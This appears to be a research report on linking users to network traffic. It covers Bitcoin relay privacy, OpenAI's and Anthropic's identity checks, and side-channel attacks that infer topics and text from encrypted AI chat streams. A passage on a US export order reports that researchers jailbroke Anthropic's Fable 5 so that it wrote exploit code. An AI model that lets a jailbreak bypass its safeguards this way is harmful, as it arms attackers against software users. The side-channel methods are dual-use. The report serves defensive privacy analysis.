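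Denby and colleagues found in simulations that choosing the next computer at random for every payment would expose senders, because each payment from the same sender would take a new route and give an attacker another clue. An attacker who knew how the network's computers were connected could identify the senders after seeing fewer than ten payments from each. In the design by Denby and colleagues, a computer instead forwards everything it receives from a given neighbour to the same next computer, and changes these pairings about every ten minutes.

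Dandelion would have protected clients behind NAT, the target of the 2014 method, less well. MarcoFalke (2018) opened *Dandelion transaction relay (BIP 156)*, an attempt to add Dandelion to Bitcoin Core. A participant in the discussion noticed that such clients would never carry other people's payments along a stem, so anyone who received a stem payment directly from one would know that the client had made it. Dandelion would still have been an improvement for these clients. If a tenth of all servers were spying, a client that sent its payment to one server would reach a spy 10% of the time, whereas one that sent it to eight would reach at least one spy about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

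Denby and colleagues didn't claim to protect people who were watched by an internet provider or connected only to an attacker. They advised anyone worried about being singled out to keep using Tor.

Bitcoin never adopted Dandelion. Computers on the stem would have had to store payments that the rest of the network hadn't yet seen, and the developers couldn't find a safe way to do this. If a computer kept one store for all its neighbours, an attacker might be able to probe it and learn the routes. A separate store for each neighbour would use a lot of resources. Wallets also let people replace a payment with one that carries a higher fee, or send a second payment that depends on the first, and both features made the problem harder. MarcoFalke closed the attempt in July 2019 because he saw no simple way to support these features without making denial-of-service attacks possible.

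The project that keeps Bitcoin's formal proposals marked Dandelion as rejected in August 2020. ysangkok (2020), in *Reject 156 (expired)*, had checked six other Bitcoin programs and found it in none of them. But Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, has used it since 2020, according to uncensoredtech's *Dandelion is not dead*. The Rage's *Improving Baselayer Privacy with Dandelion++* reports that Mimblewimble, another privacy-focused design, uses it too.

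Bitcoin still has the leak that Dandelion was meant to close. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results on the real network came from ordinary relaying, but they concern servers and don't measure how well the entry-node method would work on clients today.

### Private broadcast and its flaw

When MarcoFalke closed the Dandelion attempt, he suggested a simpler first step in which a wallet would send its payment to one other computer, which would broadcast it, so nobody would have to store strangers' unpublished payments. Bitcoin Core 31.0, announced on 21 April in *Bitcoin Core v31.0 Released* (Chow, 2026), has a similar option called private broadcast that also hides the sender. It sends payments only through Tor or I2P, another anonymity network, and opens a separate connection for each payment.

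If private broadcast works as intended, the recipient doesn't learn the sender's IP address and can't tell that two payments came from the same person. The sender's usual entry nodes don't receive the payment directly from the sender, so they can't reveal its origin by having it before other nodes. Some private broadcast connections leave Tor through exit relays. An attacker could have blocked that route under the old ban rule, so private broadcast also benefits from the repair.

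Private broadcast is off by default, so Bitcoin Core still sends a user's own payments to every connected computer with which it exchanges transactions. When switched on, it covers only payments submitted through a particular technical command, not those made in the ordinary way with the built-in wallet.

In June 2026, Bitcoin Core warned that private broadcast could reveal the sender's IP address, which it was supposed to hide. When an encrypted connection through Tor failed, the software sometimes tried again with an older, unencrypted protocol and connected directly to the other computer instead of through Tor. This was unlikely to happen by chance, but a malicious recipient could cause it. Only some configurations were affected, and connections to onion services were safe because the software kept them inside Tor.

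Until a fix arrived, users could protect themselves by turning the feature off or by sending all their Bitcoin traffic through Tor. The notice warned that the second option would make it easier for an attacker to surround them with computers the attacker controlled, much the same danger that Biryukov and Pustogarov described in 2014.

Version 31.1 fixed the leak by keeping the second attempt on the privacy network. It also stops private-broadcast connections from changing the software's list of other computers, according to Bitcoin Core's *v31.1 Release Notes*. The notes don't include a reason for that change, but the 2014 researchers had left their identifying mark in the same list.

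## How do AI companies verify who their users are?

A Bitcoin server could identify a misbehaving computer on the network only by its IP address, so its penalties applied to everyone who shared that address. An AI company can instead ask a customer for a passport. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has checked the identity of some of its API customers since April 2025, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, was introducing identity checks by June 2026.

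OpenAI uses some of the banks' terms, putting individuals through "know your customer" checks and companies through "Know Your Business" checks. Egan and Heim's proposal would have covered only the few customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model. Far more people use finished models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic verifies all of them, and each company largely decides for itself whom to check and when.

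### What OpenAI asks of API customers

On OpenAI's API, an "organisation" is the account to which API keys belong, whether that account belongs to a large company or a single developer. The first version of the check, Verified Organization, gave an organisation access to more advanced models if someone showed a government-issued ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the ID had to come from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and that nobody could use one ID for several organisations at once.

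OpenAI's current verification process, described in its *API Organization Verification*, has two parts, and a customer may have to pass one or both. In the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, address and often a registration or tax number, and explains what it does or what it wants OpenAI's models for. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and screen the organisation for risk. In the identity check, a person photographs a physical ID and may have to take a selfie that matches it. OpenAI does not accept scans, screenshots or digital driving licences.

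OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. This helps enforce bans, because someone whose organisation has been banned can't verify another with the same passport, though they might still borrow somebody else's.

Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. The check therefore restricts access to certain models and features, and a developer may be able to use the rest of the API without showing an ID. However, OpenAI warns in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it still occasionally asks individual users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions.

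Analysts who spoke to IT Brew (2025) saw the original check as only a first step. One of them, Avivah Litan, pointed out that criminals can get into a machine that is logging in and "just hijack the credential". A company that has verified a customer therefore can't be sure who is using the account later. Litan wanted companies to also watch each account for abnormal behaviour.

### Stricter checks for cybersecurity work

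OpenAI checks people most strictly when they want its models to be less cautious about computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the programme that February, explains why. A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to repair them or from someone who wants to exploit them, and the wording may be identical. Refusing all such requests hinders defenders, while granting them all helps attackers. Knowing who the customer is gives OpenAI information that the request alone doesn't provide.

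OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers it at two levels. Daybreak Blue makes some models less likely to refuse tasks such as analysing malware or deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. Daybreak Red extends this to the newest general models and to models that OpenAI built for security work, though one of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but OpenAI grants Red only to organisations, with rare exceptions. OpenAI therefore wants to know more about customers who seek access to models that could be more useful to an attacker.

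An organisation that applies for extra access fills in a form, and then Persona, an identity-verification company, contacts it to carry out the Know Your Business check. OpenAI then assesses for itself whether the applicant is eligible and suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An approved organisation chooses which of its staff and API projects get the extra access, but it may not resell that access or build it into a product for others. Otherwise, people OpenAI had not checked could use it.

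For individuals, the process includes a government ID, further identity checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. The key holds a secret number that never leaves it. When the member signs in, OpenAI sends a fresh challenge, which the key signs with the secret number. OpenAI checks the signature against a matching public number that it stored when the member registered the key. A thief who has the member's password, or who lures them to a fake login page, still can't produce the signature.

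OpenAI tightened this requirement in stages. It first told individual members to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June 2026, and let organisations confirm instead that their own sign-in system resists phishing. It then announced that individuals would need hardware keys from 1 September, and later gave existing members until 1 October. Passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager don't count. Members who stop meeting the security rules can lose the extra access, and have to repeat the identity check to get it back.

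The hardware key addresses part of Litan's objection. It protects against stolen passwords, but less well against someone who has taken over a computer where the member is already signed in. A member can also give the key to someone else.

Programs that use the API send an API key instead of signing in with a hardware key, and anyone who sees the API key can copy it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from IP addresses that the customer has listed in advance, so a copied key is of little use from anywhere else. Here the IP address helps protect the customer's credentials rather than identify the customer, whom OpenAI has already checked.

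When a verified firm builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API, OpenAI generally doesn't ask the chatbot's users for ID. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but doesn't require, that such firms attach a stable label for each user to that user's requests. The label is a pseudonym that lets OpenAI block one person without necessarily learning who they are. Without labels, OpenAI may suspend the whole firm over suspicious cybersecurity activity.

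### What Anthropic asks, and who keeps the documents

Anthropic also uses Persona. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify themselves when they want to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. It doesn't name the capabilities. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie with a phone. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

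Anthropic added the business check recently; in June 2026, it described only a check on individuals. It doesn't say whether either check applies to API accounts. The business check may well cover some of them, since many businesses use Claude through the API. OpenAI is much clearer about which API customers have to verify and what they get for it.

Anthropic decides what Persona may use the data for and how long Persona keeps it. Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie images. Anthropic's staff can look at them through Persona's system, for example when a user appeals a decision, but Anthropic doesn't keep copies.

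### The order to shut out foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to exclude people by nationality, which the company had no quick way to do.

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. For Fable 5, Anthropic also insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

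Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the directive that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

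The letter didn't specify the national security concern. Anthropic later gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

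The company complied with the order but thought a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. This is the company's account, and the Commerce Department never gave its own. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department relented in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nineteen days after it went offline.

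The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

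None of Anthropic's published commitments involves checking customers' nationality. The directive had restricted who could use the models, but the two sides settled the matter by changing the safeguards and the government's role in testing them.

### Why nationality was hard to check

Anthropic said it cut everyone off because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Any further conclusion from the episode about what the company knows about its users is inference, but its published identity checks are consistent with that explanation. In June it was asking for ID in only a few situations, and even users who had verified might have shown a driving licence, which often doesn't state citizenship.

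Mythos 5 is a stronger example because it had so few customers. Anthropic had chosen these partners and presumably knew the organisations well, yet it cut them off too. An AI company can know which firm it is dealing with without knowing the nationality of every employee who uses the firm's account. Anthropic's new business check wouldn't change this, because a registration number shows where a firm is registered but not who works there.

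The directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so checking IP addresses would not have been a substitute for checking nationality. A German working in Boston would have looked eligible, and an American visiting Berlin would not.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that complying with such an order involves more than the people who log in. If a business has connected the model to an internal tool or an automated agent, a foreign employee can reach the model through it without having an account. US law can treat this as a "deemed export", meaning giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as exporting it even if it never leaves the country. The firm advised businesses to find out which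 of their employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the two models, directly or indirectly.

If the government issues more orders like this one, these businesses would probably have to do much of the work of checking nationality. They usually know who they employ but may know much less about the public who use their products.

The episode leaves open the possibility that an AI company could check nationality. The order took effect at once, but Anthropic already had a contractor that examined passports. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept Fable 5 available to people who could prove US citizenship. Anthropic didn't offer this during the nineteen days. It had called the order a misunderstanding and was trying to get it lifted, so it may have seen no point in building a system to check citizenship.

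### Objections to document checks

Identity checks produce a store of passport images and face photographs. If someone steals them, users can't change their faces as they would a password. Anthropic says it asks for as little data as it needs, encrypts it, and doesn't use it for marketing or to train models. Persona, a contractor, stores the images, so a break-in at Anthropic wouldn't necessarily expose them. A break-in at Persona might, and OpenAI's applicants depend on the same contractor. Anthropic also says it will disclose identity data when valid legal process requires it, so a court can find out who a verified user is. Cryptographic credentials might avoid some of this storage, but neither company offers them as an alternative to showing a document.

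People can also fail a check for reasons unrelated to misuse. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer describes trying to verify an organisation with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then changed the account to match the English name on their passport, but couldn't try again. This single complaint doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, which don't allow staff to override a result or give further details of why someone failed. People who fail do keep their existing access.

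OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue and removed access from the individuals affected. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't promise to readmit them. Anthropic gives users more chances to correct a problem, at least in its written policy, which lets them try several times, submit a different document, use a help form and appeal.

### Russian passports and the rules on location

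The most disputed cases concern Russians. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), published on 29 October, collected complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia described much the same, and another user appealed without success.

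Anthropic's rules don't mention citizenship. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that they exclude three groups:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region, such as Russia or China
- companies registered in such a region, and their employees wherever they are
- companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

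Each exclusion requires different evidence. An IP address helps with the first, though a VPN can hide the user's real address. The second requires business records and some knowledge of where a person works, and the third requires ownership records. A passport doesn't establish whether any of the three applies, although it might make a company suspicious about the first two.

The timing suggests that the passports caused the bans, but the reports come from people who were banned, and Russians who passed had little reason to post about it. Some users with Chinese passports passed, although China is also an unsupported country. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans.

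Anthropic may have asked these accounts for ID because it already suspected them of breaking its location rules. In June it listed opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban after verification. In early October it was also reportedly blocking VPN users in unsupported regions. A user in Georgia published an unauthenticated letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" and a review by staff. If the letter is real, the company probably had evidence beyond a passport.

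Users noticed that the bans affected Russians who lived abroad without a residence permit. Anthropic may therefore have been treating a Russian passport as a sign that its holder lived in Russia, unless another document showed otherwise. For people who have moved, guessing residence from a passport would be about as unreliable as guessing nationality from an IP address. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them.

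## What does encrypted traffic to an AI model reveal?

A customer's internet provider can record the encrypted traffic between the customer and an AI company, even though it plays no part in the company's identity checks. Researchers have found that such a recording can reveal the topic of a conversation, which model or tool is answering, and sometimes a rough version of the text.

### Why streaming leaks

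A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending tokens as the model produces them so that the user can start reading immediately. Each token, or small group of tokens, crosses the network in its own encrypted message.

TLS normally makes an encrypted message longer than the original by a fixed amount, so a long word produces a bigger message than a short one. The time between messages also varies, partly because some systems produce several easy tokens at once and slow down for harder ones. An answer about contract law will usually differ from one about a skin rash in both message size and timing.

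In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used token lengths to reconstruct plausible sentences from AI assistants' answers. Some providers then began to disguise the lengths. Later researchers studied what an observer could still learn when the lengths were disguised, and what an observer could learn without recovering any text.

### Spotting one topic

Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested in *Whisper Leak* whether an observer could tell that a conversation was about one particular subject. The observer might be an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi. They can record traffic but not decrypt or change it, and they have trained a classifier on example traffic from the same AI service.

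The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version up to 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated Quora questions on topics such as rainbows and coding bootcamps. They trained the classifier on 80 of the versions and tested whether it could recognise the other 20.

Their score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the subject) with recall (the share of conversations on the subject that the classifier flags). The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. For most models, message sizes were enough, and timing added little. The classifiers improved with more training data, and were still improving when the researchers reached about 121,000 conversations with one model.

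### One conversation in ten thousand

Nearly half of the conversations in that data were about money laundering. Such questions are rare in real traffic, so false alarms matter much more there.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is on the subject, and that a classifier catches every one of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. For each real conversation it would also flag

9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

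innocent ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. If it caught only a fifth of the real conversations, there would be 50 innocent ones for each real one. For half of its flags to be right, it could then afford only one false alarm in 50,000.

McDonald and Bar Or report much better results at the same ratio. For 17 of the 28 models, they project that an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision. For eight models, precision stays at 100% even when the observer catches half. When Microsoft announced the work, it concluded that a government or internet provider could reliably identify users who asked about a chosen subject.

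The test was too small to establish this. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 innocent conversations, so "100%" would mean that none of them set off a false alarm. For a classifier that catches half of the real conversations, a single false alarm would lower the projected precision to 10.5%, the figure the researchers give for four of the models. Zero false alarms in 2,340 conversations is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3/2,340, or about 0.13%, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, a classifier that caught a fifth of the real conversations would flag about 64 innocent ones for each real one it caught.

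The precision figures are projections, according to both the paper and Microsoft's announcement. The innocent questions may also have been too easy to distinguish from questions about money laundering. A random sample from Quora probably contains few questions about tax evasion or bank fraud, which would be harder to tell apart.

However, an observer could watch the same person for months. Several flags on one connection are stronger evidence than one, although a student of banking law might trigger the same false alarm every week. Longer conversations, which the researchers didn't test, would also give a classifier more data. On present evidence, an observer could use the method to choose connections for closer attention, but a single flag would be weak grounds for accusing anyone.

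### Which model is answering

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify the model and the kind of request instead of a single topic. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarising and writing code, and sent each one 100 times to ten models, which gave them 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task. (An agent is a program in which a model plans steps and carries them out with tools.)

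The headline accuracy is 97.7% for identifying the model, 76.7% for the category of prompt and up to 90.7% for the agents' task. The detailed results are somewhat lower, at 95.7%, 67.4% and about 86%. Random guessing would give 10%, 17% and 10%. The 67.4% comes from the model's answers alone. The researchers left out the requests because some categories had much longer prompts than others, and the classifier could have used that length to tell them apart.

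These conditions favoured the observer. The classifier was trained on examples of every model, category and task, and only had to choose from a closed list. It also received each interaction already separated from other traffic. The researchers ran small, open models on their own server, so the traffic didn't pass through a commercial provider's defences. Accuracy in identifying the model fell only from 98.5% to 92.2% when the list grew from five models to twenty, but rewording the prompts cut it from 93.2% to 69.5%. Accuracy in identifying the agents' task fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training examples.

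Pouryousef and colleagues removed IP addresses from the data. This made identifying the model harder than it might be in practice, since the server's address often shows which company is answering. It also means we can't learn anything from their results about linking a user to an address.

### Which agent is in use

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines custom versions of ChatGPT that people build for particular jobs, such as drawing diagrams or searching medical papers. Its system, AgentPrint, relies on the traffic patterns produced by the tools these agents use. For example, an agent that makes pictures writes a description, pauses while the picture is being made, and then sends a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst when it retrieves pages and another when the agent summarises them.

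The observer in this study is on the user's local network or along the route. They can tell when the user is talking to ChatGPT, for instance by recognising its IP addresses, and have collected sample traffic from the 50 popular agents they want to detect. The researchers also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and that the traffic includes no other web browsing.

AgentPrint's F1 score, another combination of precision and recall, was 0.866 when the user was certain to be using one of the 50 agents and 0.848 when the user might be using some other agent. Both figures include traffic between the user's browser and other websites, such as those the agent linked to. With only the traffic to and from ChatGPT, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812. The researchers designed their prompts to trigger each agent's special abilities and excluded agents that used no tools. Ordinary use would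 probably be harder to classify, because AgentPrint most often confused agents that mainly returned plain text.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then tested whether a person's choice of agents reveals their occupation. They asked 49 people which agents they would use at work, rather than recording their traffic, and added errors to the answers at the rate AgentPrint had made them. They then guessed each person's occupation from about a dozen broad categories. The right category was among the top three guesses for 69% of the participants, but 33 of the 49 belonged to the three largest categories, so naming those three every time would have been right for 67%. The first guess is better evidence because it was right for 46%, whereas always guessing "manager", the most common category, would have been right for 27%.

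### Reconstructing the conversation

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover both the victim's question and the model's answer. It assumes an observer who knows which model is in use and can use the same application as the victim. The observer stores thousands of their own conversations together with the traffic each one produced. NetEcho then finds the stored conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's. One language model drafts an answer that would fit the victim's traffic, and another generates a likely question for that answer.

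The researchers tested NetEcho on medical questionnaires and contract clauses, and reported an average success rate of 95%. They counted a case as a success if the recovered text was at least 50% similar to the original, which is a low bar for documents that resemble one another. In the medical test, the stored questions that NetEcho started from already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victim's question, and with the GPT-4o API the final reconstruction scored no higher.

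Comparing the wording shows better how much the traffic contributed. The researchers built a chatbot on GPT-4o that streamed its answers one token at a time. NetEcho's reconstructions of the chatbot's answers about contracts scored 0.86 for character-by-character similarity, against 0.42 for the stored answers NetEcho started from, so the traffic clearly revealed much of the text. The score was only 0.49 for the GPT-4o API, which usually sent two tokens together. The API reconstructions were also slightly further in meaning from the originals than the stored answers were.

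Topics were easier to recover than text. When choosing among ten legal topics, the observer was right 81% of the time for the GPT-4o API and 89% for the chatbot. With 100 topics of very uneven popularity, the observer scored 80% and 92%. Collecting the 80,000 examples for that test cost $1,000.

Grouping tokens seems to have provided most of the API's protection. A customer whose program receives answers directly from a provider may therefore reveal less than someone using a third-party chatbot that runs on the same model.

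### What padding and grouping leave behind

Cloudflare responded to the 2024 work by padding each message with filler of random length. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying other providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined or never replied.

On Microsoft's Azure service, padding reduced the topic classifier's score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even a small drop in this score can matter a lot when the target topic is rare. In the main experiment, which used no padding, the classifier scored 93.4% for the same model and service. Yet if one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic, and the classifier had to find a fifth of those conversations, its projected precision was only 1.5%. This is consistent with Microsoft's judgement that its padding removes the practical risk, though McDonald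 and Bar Or add that better methods could change that.

Padding does not hide the timing, and how much the timing reveals depends on the model. Using only the number of tokens that arrived together, Zhang, Wu and colleagues identified the topic of GPT-4o's answers no better than chance. For DeepSeek's API, they were right 73% of the time with medical topics and 54% with legal ones. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once when it can, so the timing of its answers depends on the text.

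Sending tokens in larger groups hides the length of each token and some of the timing. McDonald and Bar Or found in simulations that groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. They didn't know why. Grouping also failed to protect two of Alibaba's models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time. Large groups make an answer appear in bursts, so providers have a reason to keep groups small.

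A provider can also insert dummy messages. McDonald and Bar Or found that this lowered the score for GPT-4o mini by about five points but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. In NetEcho's simulations, adding up to 20% dummy messages made an average difference of only two percentage points.

The researchers disagree about whether OpenAI pads its API traffic. Zhang, Wu and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare claimed to pad API traffic. But McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI had added random filler to its streamed responses two months earlier. NetEcho's figures for the GPT-4o API may describe the service before that change.

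The AI company's padding also protects only part of the route when someone uses another firm's app. The padded answer goes to the firm's server, which removes the padding and often streams the text to the user one token at a time. An observer near the user can then see the original pattern. Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection only in the big providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

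Padding was designed to hide text. AgentPrint still got its results from ChatGPT because filler in each message doesn't hide a long wait followed by a picture. To hide that pattern, a provider would have to reshape the traffic of the whole exchange, which would slow it down or use more data.

Microsoft suggests that users connect through a VPN, or turn off streaming where the service allows it. Without streaming, the service sends the whole answer at once, and an observer learns little more than its total length and how long it took.

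### The account remains hidden

The Bitcoin researchers started with a pseudonym visible to anyone in a payment and had to find the IP address behind it. An observer of AI traffic already sees the connection and its IP addresses, and the studies show how that observer might infer what someone is using the connection for. None of these methods recovers the account name or the API key, although timing attacks on some other services can recover a pseudonym.

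A better classifier alone wouldn't change this. All customers who ask a model about money laundering get similar answers, so the traffic pattern that reveals the topic doesn't distinguish one account from another. If a conversation contained the user's name, NetEcho might in principle recover it. But NetEcho fills in likely words that fit the traffic, so it would probably get an unusual name wrong.

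How much an observer knows about a user depends on where on the network they are watching. An internet provider can look up the subscriber, and a café's Wi-Fi can tell one laptop from another, but someone further along the route may see only a shared address. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of AI agents that employees run without approval, points out that even a company watching its own network sees an encrypted connection to an AI service but not which program on the laptop opened it. If an employee had a work account and a personal account with the same provider, the company couldn't tell which one was in use from the traffic patterns in these studies.

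## Could an outsider link an AI account to an IP address?

The closest published case to an AI customer is a cryptocurrency user whose wallet works through a company's server. Many Bitcoin and Ethereum users don't run a computer on the network. They install a wallet app that sends their transactions to a company, whose computers pass them on to the network. MetaMask, an Ethereum wallet with over 30 million users, relies entirely on one such service, Infura.

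This arrangement defeats the 2014 method because a wallet user's transaction enters the network through the company's computers, so a listener would find only the company's IP address. But *Time Tells All* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an on-path observer can still link a wallet user's IP address to their pseudonym. In the paper's tests, the method succeeded more than 95% of the time after three or four transactions.

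### Matching traffic to the public history

The public history shows roughly when the network confirmed each transaction and which pseudonym made it. After a user sends a transaction, the wallet automatically checks with the company's server so it can notify the user once the network confirms it. The server's reply confirming the transaction therefore reaches the user shortly after the transaction appears in the public history.

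The researchers trained a classifier to recognise these encrypted replies by their size and the pattern of messages around them. It was 99.7% accurate on Ethereum. An observer who spots one of these replies knows the user made one of the transactions confirmed in the previous half-minute or so. On Ethereum, that leaves about 390 possible pseudonyms on average.

The observer then waits for more transactions from the same IP address, makes a new list of candidates each time, and keeps only the pseudonyms that are on every list. Suppose a network has a million users and each transaction leaves 1,000 candidates, including the right one. Any other user has about one chance in a thousand of being on a given list. Of the 999 wrong candidates on the first list, about

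999 × (1,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 1

will also be on the second by chance. After a third transaction, the expected number of wrong candidates falls to about 0.001, so the right pseudonym will almost certainly be the only one left.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent and that everyone is equally active. But a few pseudonyms are active almost constantly. The busiest one in the researchers' Ethereum data made 0.64% of all transactions in August 2024, enough to put it on about 95% of the lists. Wang and colleagues calculated that at least one wrong pseudonym would remain after three rounds 98% of the time. When they excluded the most active 0.03% of users, this fell to 1.5%.

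The method can't single out those very active users. When the researchers tested it on some of them, it narrowed the candidates to about 17 on average. Less active users can also make several transactions in a short burst, which is why the researchers got better results with three transactions than with two.

### How strong the evidence is

Unlike the Bitcoin researchers of 2014, the observer needs a privileged position on the network, such as that of an internet provider, an employer that monitors its own network, or a government that monitors the routers at its borders. But the observer only has to watch traffic, and needs no help from the wallet's maker or the company that runs the server. In 2024 several of the same researchers had linked Ethereum wallets to IP addresses by sending their own transactions through the victim's router. That method required paying transaction fees and was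 easier to detect.

For ethical reasons, Wang and colleagues simulated users instead of monitoring real ones. Each of the 90 simulated users, located in Sydney, Zurich and Nanjing, copied the timing of a real person's Ethereum transactions, and the researchers recorded the traffic at routers they had placed along its path. Over two weeks, the simulated users made 1,099 transactions on Ethereum's test network. With three transactions from each user, the method found the right pseudonym 96.8% of the time.

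On the real Ethereum network, the figure was 95.3%, but the researchers made only 100 transactions there. These can form at most 33 separate groups of three, so the figure rests on few independent trials. It still agrees with their mathematical model. If the classifier recognises 99% of the replies, it recognises three in a row about 97% of the time. Multiplying this by the 98.5% chance that no wrong pseudonym survives gives 95.6%. By this calculation, the observer fails more often because the classifier misses a reply than because a wrong pseudonym survives.

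With four transactions, the method succeeded 97.7% of the time on Bitcoin's test network and 96.6% of the time on the test network of Solana, a third cryptocurrency. The researchers didn't try it on the real networks, but they calculated from the public transaction histories that it would succeed at least 96% of the time on Bitcoin and 90% to 94% on Solana.

All these rates depend on the observer seeing enough transactions from one IP address. A phone may change its address between transactions, and some of its traffic may take a route that the observer can't see. If several wallet users share a public address through NAT, an observer outside the NAT will combine different people's lists and may end up with no candidates. The 2014 method could tell such users apart. An internet provider that runs the NAT can also tell its customers apart, so carrier-grade NAT gives no protection from the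 provider.

The researchers notified three blockchain projects and nine wallet makers. Ten of the twelve acknowledged the problem, and seven of those confirmed that the attack worked. Electrum, which makes a Bitcoin wallet, paid a $5,000 bounty and added the researchers' suggested countermeasures to new versions of its wallet and server software. Sparrow, another Bitcoin wallet, reduced the number of requests it sends and was working on further changes. The Ethereum Foundation gave the researchers a grant of about $47,000 to study the attack and possible defences.

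A complete fix is difficult because wallets and servers have to change together. Padding would hide the size of the messages but not how often the wallet sends them. Random delays would obscure the timing, but users would wait longer to learn whether a payment had gone through.

### What an outsider needs

The wallet study suggests three conditions for linking a pseudonym to an IP address by timing:

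1. A public record shows what the pseudonym did and when.
2. The observer can see the user's traffic well enough to tell when the user acted.
3. The user acts several times from the same IP address, so that the observer can rule out coincidences.

The 2014 method did not need the third condition because a client's entry nodes could identify the client from a single payment. The method still depended on the public record for the pseudonym.

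| How the person connects | Public, timed record | Who can see the user's traffic | Repeated events | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs Bitcoin software behind NAT | Yes | Entry nodes, which relay the user's messages to other participants; on-path observers | Not essential | Biryukov and colleagues linked 59.9% of payments on the test network and estimated 11% for the real one |
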